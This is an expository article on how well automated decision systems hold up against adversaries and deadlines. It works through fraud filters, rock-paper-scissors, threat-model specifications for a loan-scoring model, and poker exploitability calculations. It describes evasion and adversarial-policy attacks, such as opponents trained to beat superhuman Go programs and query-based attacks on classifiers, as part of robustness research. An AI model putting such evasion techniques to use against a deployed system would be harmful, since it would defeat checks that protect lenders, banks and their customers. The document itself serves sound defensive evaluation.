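# Robustness of automated decision-making against opponents and time pressure

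## What it means for a machine's decisions to hold up against an opponent

In automated decision-making, a machine follows a decision procedure, a fixed method that turns what the machine observes into a decision. The decision might be whether to block a payment, grant a loan, take a pawn or raise a bid. The procedure may be a scoring rule with a dozen terms or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

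Robustness concerns a procedure's worst-case performance, which is how well it does against the most damaging opponent within stated limits. Builders usually report average-case performance, which is how well it does on ordinary cases or against typical rivals. An opponent is any person or machine that gains from the procedure's errors and acts to cause them. Time also matters, since a procedure that decides well in a minute may decide badly in a second. Much of the evidence comes from games, which have exact rules and undisputed scores.

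### Random error and opposition

Accidental problems such as a smudged lens, a dropped connection or a mistyped address aren't aimed at the machine's weaknesses, so an engineer can measure the error rate on a sample of past cases and expect roughly the same rate next month. That estimate is unreliable against an opponent, who can choose cases the machine is likely to get wrong.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. It catches 90 frauds, misses 10 and wrongly blocks 50 honest payments, so it makes 60 mistakes and is 99.4% accurate. The fraudsters then vary the amount, shop and time of day until they find a variant that passes, and most of them switch to it. In the next 10,000 payments, the unchanged filter catches 10 of 100 frauds and again blocks 50 honest payments. It now makes 140 mistakes, so its accuracy falls only to 98.6%, although the share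 of fraud it catches falls from 90% to 10%.

Accuracy hardly changes because 99% of the payments are honest and the fraudsters changed only the other 1%. A filter that approved everything would score 99.0%, so by this measure the bank would now do better with no filter. A random fault that also added 80 mistakes, spread evenly over the 10,000 payments, would on average have affected fewer than one of the 100 frauds.

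The fraudsters needed only to submit payments and see which went through, without seeing how the filter worked inside. Researchers call this black-box access. An attacker with gray-box access can also run the machine's neural network on any input and read its output, but cannot see its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. If the bank now reruns its filter on last year's frauds, it will get the same 90% as before. That is a static test, which uses attacks collected before the defence existed. The fraudsters ran an adaptive attack, designed against this particular filter. An opponent need not be a criminal. A loan applicant games the scoring rule by moving debts between accounts to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay.

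Theorists make the same distinction, which *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) illustrates with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the stochastic version, each machine pays out from a fixed distribution, so the gambler can learn which is best by sampling them many times. In the adversarial version, someone may set the payouts to hurt the gambler, so past payouts are not a reliable guide to future ones.

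*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared the effects of removing legal moves from game-playing programs at random and at an adversary's choice. The adversary's relative damage tended to grow with the size of the game, though this trend is based on four game sizes and the paper does not claim it as a law. The damage depended more on whether a program lost moves in the few situations where losing one was especially harmful than on how many it lost. Training on random removals did not sufficiently protect programs against an adversary that looked for those situations.

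### Rock-paper-scissors

In a game, a decision procedure is called a policy. A policy in rock-paper-scissors is just three probabilities. For example, a player might show rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

Every policy breaks even against a rival who picks at random, so even a million rounds against one would not expose this player's lean towards rock. A rival who always shows paper wins 40% of the rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest, gaining an average of 0.1 points a round. Always showing rock would gain nothing, and always showing scissors would lose 0.1, so constant paper is the best response, the play that scores highest against this fixed policy.

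Exploitability is how much more a best response wins from a fixed policy than it could win from perfect play. For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = (most that any rival can win from π) − (most that any rival can win from perfect play).

Perfect play here means choosing each move one third of the time. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when both players do this, they are at the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. No opponent can beat perfect play on average, so the second term is 0 and the leaning player's exploitability is 0.1. Published figures need careful reading because Murphy and *Student of Games* (2021) both average exploitability over the two players. Under that convention, if the leaning player faces a perfect one, the pair scores 0.05 for the same weakness.

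Language models have trouble playing this game perfectly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that knew the model's move probabilities. Aligned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, became more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever did, and tended to be more predictable after a win or a tie. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model told to choose at random still showed biases that ten strong bots could exploit, whereas a special prompting method kept its average score near zero.

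Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors guarantees only an average score of zero, which is a poor result against a weak opponent. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of whether language models can reason about other minds, describes models facing an opponent that had played rock 100 times in a row. The models played the three moves about equally often, which no opponent could have exploited, but playing paper every time would have won every round. Newer models are better at exploiting such patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that frontier models won more often than people did against 15 bots with patterns in their play. Measuring how exploitable the models themselves are would take a different experiment.

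A designer therefore gives up some performance for safety. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but overly conservative. It proposes a middle course in which the system must hold up with high probability instead of always. Whether that is enough depends on who picks the cases, because opponents such as the bank's fraudsters would seek out the ones where the system fails.

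### Cycles, self-play and search

Constant paper beats the leaning player but loses every round to constant scissors, and the leaning player beats constant scissors by 0.1 points a round. This is non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) treats such a loop as a sign of a genuine exploit. An attacker that beats the machine but loses to players the machine beats has found a specific weakness rather than simply become a stronger player.

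Ratings cannot show whether a machine's decisions hold up against an opponent. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every player v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w depends only on the difference, f(v) − f(w). They prove that any game in a broad class of two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins and losses across the whole population cancel out. The Elo system, which ranks players in chess and Go, assumes there is no cyclic part.

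*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the claim in its title on ratings and match records in an online strategy game. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment, and first again when the researchers recomputed ratings from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players. These are impressive average-case results, but they don't establish how exploitable the agent is. The two measures can differ considerably. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched head to head finished 28 points apart against a program trained to find a best response. The experiment had only one run per defence, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

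Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which a policy trains by playing against copies of itself. In the simplest version, each new policy is the best response to the previous one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence converges, it converges to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a sequence that starts with always playing rock never converges. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and each policy beats the one before it without being any better overall.

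An older procedure called fictitious play fixes the problem by choosing the best response to the opponent's whole record instead of the latest policy. After a long run of paper, the best response is scissors, and after enough scissors it is rock. The player still cycles through the moves, but each move's share of all rounds approaches one third. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) credits Robinson with the 1951 proof that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

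A chess or Go program, unlike one for rock-paper-scissors, looks ahead before it moves. Its search budget is the number of positions it examines, which Go programmers count in visits. The same network usually plays much better with a hundred times the budget, so a test result that omits the budget is hard to interpret. A machine short of time may also have to play with a smaller budget than the one its makers tested.

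### Interference, racing and deadlines

The bank's filter can face three kinds of pressure, and a single number for performance "under pressure" may not show which kind caused the harm.

A fraudster shapes the payments that the filter receives, and the damage depends on how well his choices exploit that filter's weaknesses. To measure the damage, a tester has to build or hire an opponent to target that particular filter. A strong general-purpose opponent is not enough because it does not tailor its choices to those weaknesses, just as a random opponent in rock-paper-scissors does not find a player's lean towards rock.

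A rival payment company competes with the filter only on speed. It may win a shop's business by approving honest customers sooner, without changing the filter's inputs or needing to know how the filter works. A filter that is impossible to fool could still lose this contest every time. Testing for this requires fast, capable competitors doing the same job, and the result goes out of date when those competitors improve, even if the filter hasn't changed.

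A deadline involves no other party. Suppose the shop's terminal times out after a tenth of a second. The tester should hold the payments fixed, vary the time allowed and record what the filter does when time runs out, including whether it blocks or approves by default. The test needs a live clock, meaning that events continue while the machine computes, because a simulation that pauses until the answer arrives will score a late answer as correct.

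Real contests often mix these pressures. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro against people at Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the board. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, the most popular setting on the site where most people play the variant. This time limit is fair to the human players, who seldom play the variant slowly. But it also left them little time to look for the program's weaknesses, and results from one time setting cannot separate the program's skill from the effect of the clock on its opponents.

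### Whether skill brings robustness

Some researchers expect a machine that keeps getting better at a contest to become harder to exploit as well. In self-play, the machine trains against a copy of itself, which can exploit any weakness it finds, and training then removes that weakness. This resembles adversarial training, in which engineers train a system on the attacks that defeated it. Theory offers some support for the expectation. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything, as in chess and Go. An equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any opponent.

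*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for optimism. It describes a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles at each skill level as the width. The top is widest in the middle and narrows toward the tip, where outcomes depend mostly on skill. Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 policies long, but the policies in it are weak. Records of human games show the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among policies that won 40 to 60% of the time. On this view, a superhuman program sits near the tip, where few policies could beat it and still lose to weaker players.

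Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* why Go should be a favourable case for robustness. Go programs far outplay humans, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial.

The opposing view is that the convergence proofs describe an idealised learner, while a real training run visits only a tiny fraction of a game as large as Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states. Even for an idealised learner, the guarantee fails for simple self-play when players hide information from each other, as in poker. Murphy warns that the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

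Records of human play don't settle the matter either, because they contain only the policies that humans choose. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet observed in full. Someone who had only ever seen rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves say that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people, since an algorithm trained to beat a given opponent can end up with a bizarre policy that beats that opponent but is otherwise weak.

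Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat a superhuman Go program. They began from the premise that the program must have weak spots, because no computer can play Go optimally. They granted that these might be very hard to find, since self-play tends to expose the easy ones, so they tracked how much computing their attack used as well as its win rate. Anyone can beat a program by training a better one for longer, but that would not reveal hidden weaknesses.

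## Stating who the opponent is and what counts as failure

Before testing a machine against an opponent, a tester has to write down who that opponent is and which outcomes count as failure. Security researchers call this a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A lender's claim that its scoring model "resists manipulation" has both problems, because the lender can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic and a critic can refute the claim by bribing a clerk.

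The right specification depends on the purpose of the test. A company protecting a spam filter from outsiders may assume that they cannot access the model. A test of how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail should give the attacker every advantage, even if an attack is unlikely, because a deliberate search finds rare failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

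### What the opponent wants and may do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage they intend. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong decisions that suit the attacker, as when a fraudulent payment gets past a bank's filter. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely answers. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative systems such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions.

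The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities. Five concern what the attacker can alter: some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs that reach the finished system. The sixth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. Query access alone allows an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the system run slowly or use more energy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, also lists disrupted timing among the effects an attacker can cause. If a machine works to a deadline, its specification should therefore state whether the opponent can slow it down.

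A capability also needs a limit. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually allow only small changes. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) below some small number ε. Carlini and colleagues then give a common measure of robustness:

worst-case loss = average over cases (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

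Here f is the system, y the correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one. The tester looks for the most damaging permitted change to each ordinary case, records the loss, and averages the losses across cases. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate average-case performance, but testers usually can't compute the maximum inside the brackets exactly. They report the worst change they found, and a better attacker may find a worse one.

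For many decisions, it is wrong to assume that the opponent can make only small changes. A malware author, for example, can rewrite an entire program as long as it still does its harm. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that for fraud and similar problems, the cost of an attack can matter more than whether anyone notices the change, and that some successes are worth more to the attacker than others. The opponent's permitted actions should also include crude ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using mathematical optimisation.

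### What the opponent knows, spends and learns

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. NIST's taxonomy uses "gray-box" for anything between that and black-box access, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Go researchers use "gray-box" for an attacker who can query the system but can't see its weights, which is closer to NIST's black-box access. Because the labels vary, a specification should state whether the attacker sees the training data, the weights, the numerical score or only the final decision.

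Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it, such as fresh random numbers for each decision. One fixed random number added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the system.

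The attacker's budget covers money, queries and computing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and constraints. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A cap of 50 queries might therefore stop many of these attacks, and a cap of 100,000 would probably stop very few.

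The specification must also state whether the attacker and the defender can adapt to each other. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they think tests against attacks that don't adapt to it are of very limited use. The defender may adapt too. Wang and colleagues assumed the Go program they attacked stayed fixed, as a downloaded program does, but a bank might update its fraud filter every week.

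### Three pass marks for a game-playing system

Failure is harder to define in a game than in fraud detection, because even an excellent player sometimes loses to a better one. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for Go programs to meet, and believe these also apply to AI systems in general.

A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunder that a human would avoid. The definition uses an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if, at any point, that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better without hindsight. The observer chooses the moment because the person could hardly guess when a usually superhuman program is about to blunder. Doing better through a lucky habit doesn't count. For example, some Go beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, which can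 happen to spoil an attack, but they would stop doing so as they improved.

This standard catches bizarre failures without penalising a program for losing to a stronger all-round player, but it misses any weakness that people share. The result depends on whether the human is an amateur or a world champion, and on which opponents the test includes. No real tester is all-knowing, so testing can show that a program fails this standard but can't prove that it passes.

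Training-compute robustness measures how much computing an attacker needs to train a winning opponent. At level p, it is the smallest amount that can train an opponent to beat the program in at least a share 1 − p of games, when the opponent uses no more computing per move than the program does. At the 10% level, for example, the opponent must win at least 90% of games. If a program took 10,000 days to train on one graphics processor and someone trains such an opponent in 500 days on the same processor, the program's relative robustness at that level is at most 5%. It could be lower, because someone else may find a method that needs less computing. An attacker who can copy the program's weights can win half the games without any training, so the figure means little unless the attacker's access is also stated.

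This pass mark catches exploits that take little computing to find but misses attacks that a person works out by hand. Once someone has published an attack, others can also use it without repeating the training. *Obfuscated Gradients* also warns that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. The two positions are compatible if the tester compares the time and money an attack takes with its reward, since an extra million dollars of computing might deter an attacker but nine extra seconds would not.

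Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the program's win rate against an opponent rises as the program gets more computing per move. Tseng and colleagues compare that rise with the program's improvement against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. A much slower rise means the program has a weakness that extra computing does not readily fix. They call this the most speculative of their three definitions. A steep improvement does not help a program that has to move before it can use the extra computing, and a program that already wins 98% of its games has little room to improve. In their experiments, some defended programs did fairly well by this measure against opponents that exposed failures under the other two definitions.

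### A specification for a loan-scoring system

Suppose a lender offers $8,000 loans, and a broker coaches rejected applicants for $400, payable on approval. The lender wants to know whether its scoring model can withstand this coaching. In NIST's terms, the broker is attempting an integrity violation with query access, gray-box knowledge and control over some inputs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opponent | A broker with 40 clients whom the model refuses on truthful answers, whichever loan term they choose |
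| Permitted actions | Overstate income by up to 15%; state any loan purpose; choose a term of 36 or 60 months |
| Forbidden actions | Altering credit-bureau records, using other people's identities, forging documents, breaking into the lender's computers |
| Knowledge | The model's inputs, its type and its training method; each approval or refusal, but no scores or weights |
| Query limit | 5 quotes per client, 200 in all, over 30 days |
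| Cost per attempt | $15 in staff time, or $3,000 for all 200 quotes |
| Computing | One ordinary workstation for 30 days |
| Timing | The broker may send up to 10 quotes at once; the model has 2 seconds for each, and a late answer counts as a refusal |
| Adaptation | The broker sees each answer before sending the next quote, and gets a new 30 days and 200 quotes whenever the lender changes the model |
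| Failure | The model approves a client; each client counts once |
| Tolerated loss | $6,000, or five approvals; a sixth fails the model |
| Ordinary service | The model must still approve at least 97% of the past borrowers whom the lender approved and who repaid |

The tolerated loss assumes that one in five of these borrowers would default and cost the lender $6,000, an average of $1,200 a loan before interest from the others. NIST's taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application, so the lender has to choose the figure. Without the last row, a model that refused everyone would pass.

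The limits on what the broker can change follow *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models. Its threat model lets borrowers influence fields they report themselves, such as income and loan purpose, but not directly edit credit-bureau records. The numbers in an application must also be consistent. At 1% interest a month, an $8,000 loan costs $265.71 a month over 36 months or $177.96 over 60. If an attack program changes the model's decision by pairing the $177.96 payment with the 36-month term, it has used an application that could not exist.

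The lender runs the test on a copy of the model, so it makes no real loans. It hires three teams to play the broker independently, gives each the full budget and counts the worst result for the lender, since a single team might miss a weakness. A broker who used all 200 quotes to win five approvals would earn $2,000 but still lose $1,000 overall. A broker who won those five within 100 quotes could stop there with a $500 profit and try the same answers on next month's clients. Each team should therefore record how many quotes it had used at each approval.

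### How specifications go wrong

A model can pass a test because the simulated opponent is weaker than a real one. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks do not fully represent what borrowers can feasibly change, what motivates them or how lenders verify their answers. Such attacks may alter fields that borrowers can't change and still miss an obvious lie about income. Filtering out impossible applications afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tester generates 100 attacks without checking whether the applications are possible, discards 95 that aren't and finds that the other five fail. The model looks safe, but an attacker who considered only possible applications from the start might have found many attacks that work. *FraudBench* acknowledges this limitation in its own filtered test and adds a second test that repairs the application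 after every step of the attack.

When scoring rules are unclear, the same result can be scored in several ways. Suppose a model should refuse 100 applicants but approves 10 of them on truthful answers, and an attack gets 18 more approved. The attack succeeded on 20% of the 90 applicants it could affect, but the model wrongly approved 28% of all 100. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack must start from a case the system got right. One attack on a superhuman Go program tricked it into passing too early, which loses under a computer ruleset, and people disputed whether this counted as a real win. Scope can also be disputed. If a broker succeeds with a forged payslip, the lender has learned something useful and may want to allow forgery in its next test, but the broker has not refuted a claim that excluded forgery.

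At the other extreme, an opponent can be so strong that every system fails. Wang and colleagues objected to another team's attack on a Go program because the attacker in effect chose one of the program's own moves, and an attacker with that power could make the program resign. *πCreds* (2026) tested a model that rates people's product expertise from their transactions. An attacker who could insert anything into the record for free moved the rating arbitrarily far from a consensus of frontier models, a result that would not help anyone choose between two designs. When the attacker had to pay for the added transactions, spending $20 produced an average error of 1.24 points and spending $100 produced 1.75, compared with 0.45 without an attack.

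Those figures would be hard to interpret if the paper had left out the dollar amounts. An attack may look better only because it had more attempts, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives the attacks it compares the same query budget. If the lender announced only that a broker had won four approvals, nobody could tell whether that took 20 quotes or 20,000. *Physical AI* warns that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable, and Vassilev and colleagues say that results in the field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods.

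## Calculating how much a perfect opponent could win: poker

The lender in the loan example hired three teams to attack its model because it could not work out the worst attack on its own. In a small enough game, a tester can calculate exactly how the most damaging opponent would play. Much of this work has been on poker, where hidden cards and bluffing make match results a poor guide to a program's weaknesses.

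### Working backwards to the best response

The tester holds the machine's policy fixed, so the chance of each of its moves is known. This leaves only the opponent's decisions to solve, and the tester works through them backward from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's last decisions, the tester calculates how likely the machine is to hold each hand, given how it has bet so far, and picks the action with the highest average winnings for the opponent. The tester records that average and moves back one decision. The average recorded at the start of the game is how much the best response wins on average.

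Let v(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average winnings when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂, and let v\* be player 1's average when both play perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the earlier definition of exploitability becomes

exploitability(π₁) = v\* − min over σ₂ of v(π₁, σ₂)

Here σ₂ ranges over every policy the opponent could choose. When researchers average this over the two seats that a poker program has to play, v\* cancels out:

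exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over σ₁ of v(σ₁, π₂) − min over σ₂ of v(π₁, σ₂) ]

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that a tester can measure how far a program is from perfect play without knowing what perfect play would earn.

The calculation normally has to visit every decision point, so it is only practical for games that are small enough. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has 288 decision points, and computing an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second, according to Timbers and colleagues. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points with fixed bet sizes, which is barely feasible, and around 10^160 with free choice of bet size, which is infeasible. The method also needs complete rules, which are not available for a problem like bank fraud detection because nobody can list everything a fraudster might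 try.

The perfect opponent in this calculation knows the machine's exact probabilities at every point. A real opponent would have to learn them, probably by losing some hands first, so exploitability is an upper limit on what a real opponent can expect to win.

### A poker game with one bet

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip. The bettor has a card that is a sure winner half the time and worthless otherwise, and the machine can't see it. The bettor can either bet 1 chip or check. Checking ends the hand, and whoever has the better card wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the machine either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot.

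Let c be the share of bets the machine calls. A winning card earns the bettor 2 chips if the machine calls and 1 if it folds, an average of 1 + c. Checking it would earn only 1, so the bettor should always bet a winner. Bluffing with a worthless card loses 1 chip if the machine calls and gains 1 if it folds, an average of 1 − 2c. Checking it earns nothing. If the bettor bluffs with a share b of worthless cards, the average over both kinds of card is

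bettor's winnings = ½ (1 + c) + ½ b (1 − 2c)

In perfect play, the machine calls half the time, so that bluffs break even, and the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless cards. The machine then faces one bluff for every two genuine bets. Calling risks 1 chip to win 2, so it breaks even too. With b = ½ and c = ½, the bettor wins ½ × 1.5 + 0 = 0.75 chips a hand.

If the machine calls 70% of bets instead, it gives up ½ × 1.7 + ¼ × (−0.4) = 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 against the perfect bettor, the same as before. It pays more to winning hands but catches more bluffs, and the two effects cancel. A bettor who never bluffs avoids the losses from caught bluffs and wins 0.85.

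| Share of bets the machine calls | Loses to a perfect bettor | Best response | Loses to the best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | Always bluff | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.75 | Always bluff | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | Any rate of bluffing | 0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.75 | Never bluff | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.75 | Never bluff | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Like the lean towards rock in rock-paper-scissors, these flaws would not show in a match against a perfect player. Results against other opponents can be misleading. An ordinary match against someone who bluffs with every worthless card would rank the 70% caller above the perfect machine, because the caller gives up only 0.65 against that opponent.

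### Limit hold'em

The same gap between a program's results in matches and its results in the worst case appears in real poker. Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, describes how a program called Cepheus came close to perfect play.

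Cepheus learned by self-play. At each decision point, the algorithm kept a running total of regret for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It chose actions in proportion to their positive regret and reset negative totals to zero, so that it could return to an action that had looked bad as soon as that action proved useful. One pass over the whole game took about an hour on 200 computers. After 1,579 passes and 68.5 days, the policy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

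The team called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably distinguish this policy from a perfect one. They imagined someone playing the best response without a mistake for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, for a total of about 61 million hands. One hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so an edge of up to 1.64 × 5 ÷ √61,000,000 big blinds, or roughly 1 mbb a hand, could not be reliably distinguished from luck.

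Bowling and colleagues then compared how much older programs lost to Cepheus with how much they lost to a best response. Most of these programs were University of Alberta entries in an annual computer poker competition.

| Program | Lost to Cepheus (mbb a hand) | Lost to a best response (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
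| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than its predecessor against Cepheus but far worse against a best response. Its builders had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the combined strategy. CFR-BR used the same simplified model of the game as Hyperborean 2011, but with an algorithm aimed at low exploitability. Hyperborean 2011 was nearly three times as exploitable as CFR-BR, yet their results against Cepheus were too close to tell apart after two million hands each. A more typical match of 100,000 hands would have been too noisy to show most of the differences in the middle column.

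One program from 2003 has no exploitability figure because it acted too slowly for the calculation to be practical. The same problem may arise with any machine that takes a long time to make each decision, even in a game of manageable size.

Human opponents were an even weaker test. Visitors to the team's website played more than 3.5 million hands, but many abandoned their matches early. The researchers kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that luck in the hands used for ranking would not inflate the measured results. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb a hand to Cepheus, more than any of the old programs did.

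### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. Programs of the mid-2010s handled this by solving a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest allowed size. Before 2016, researchers could compare these programs only by playing them against each other.

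Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced the full best response with a short-sighted one that they called local best response. It starts by treating each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands as equally likely for the program, apart from those its own cards rule out. Whenever the program acts, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that hand. To choose its own move, it assumes that there will be no further betting. If there is no bet to match, a bet of a chips into a pot of P is worth

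f × P + (1 − f) × [ w (P + a) − (1 − w) a ]

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. In the one-bet game, the formula gives 1.7 for betting a winner against the 70% caller and −0.4 for a bluff, as it should.

The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb a hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them and two older entries, and found with 97.5% confidence that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb a hand. A player who folds every hand loses less than a quarter as much, 750 mbb a hand, which is the average of the two forced bets. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

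Much of the programs' losses came from grouping hands. Local best response won thousands of mbb per hand even when it used only bet sizes that the programs already included, so there was no rounding of bets to exploit.

These figures are lower bounds. Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the true best response, but it can win much less. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 763 mbb a hand from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call for the first two rounds, it won 3,763, because it no longer bet heavily before it had much information about Slumbot's cards. Another program treated every hand separately but used only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Restricted to those actions, local best response lost 536 mbb a hand to it, although an exact calculation with the same actions showed that an opponent could win 90.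 With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403. A tester who had tried only the four actions might therefore have passed a very weak program.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

In January 2017, four professional specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand and beat each of the four players.

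Libratus began with a blueprint, a policy precomputed for a simplified game. In the last two betting rounds, it computed a more detailed policy during play, including a response to the exact bet it faced. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach in a small poker variant. Rounding an unfamiliar bet gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb a hand, and computing a new response reduced it to 119.

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually rounded an opponent's bet to a size already in its blueprint. The professionals could look for bet sizes that fell between these, and the team used the bets they tried to decide what to fix. After each day's play, Libratus analysed the opening-round bet sizes that the four had used most and how far each was from a size in the blueprint. It selected several and computed responses overnight. If a calculation had converged by morning, the new responses went into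 the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm describe these additions as universal fixes because each approximated perfect play after that bet rather than exploiting these four players.

The professionals therefore never faced a fixed program, so the result applies to Libratus together with its repair procedure. It also doesn't show how much a perfect opponent could win, which Brown and Sandholm could calculate only for scaled-down games. The prize money may have weakened the test too. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. The group would share $200,000 however badly it lost, and a player who told the others about a weakness in Libratus could reduce his own share.

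Brown and Sandholm also describe a trade-off in removing rarely used actions from the blueprint. This change tends to improve results against programs that don't adjust, but it makes a program more predictable and so more exploitable. Without it, the blueprint lost to the previous champion program by 8 mbb a hand. With it, the blueprint won by 18, although the margins of error overlap. The version that played the professionals did not use this change in the last two rounds.

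### Training a learner as the best response

Local best response depends on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method for almost any two-player zero-sum game, so they trained a neural network to beat one fixed policy and combined it with a search through possible future moves. Researchers have used the same idea to produce opponents that beat strong Go programs.

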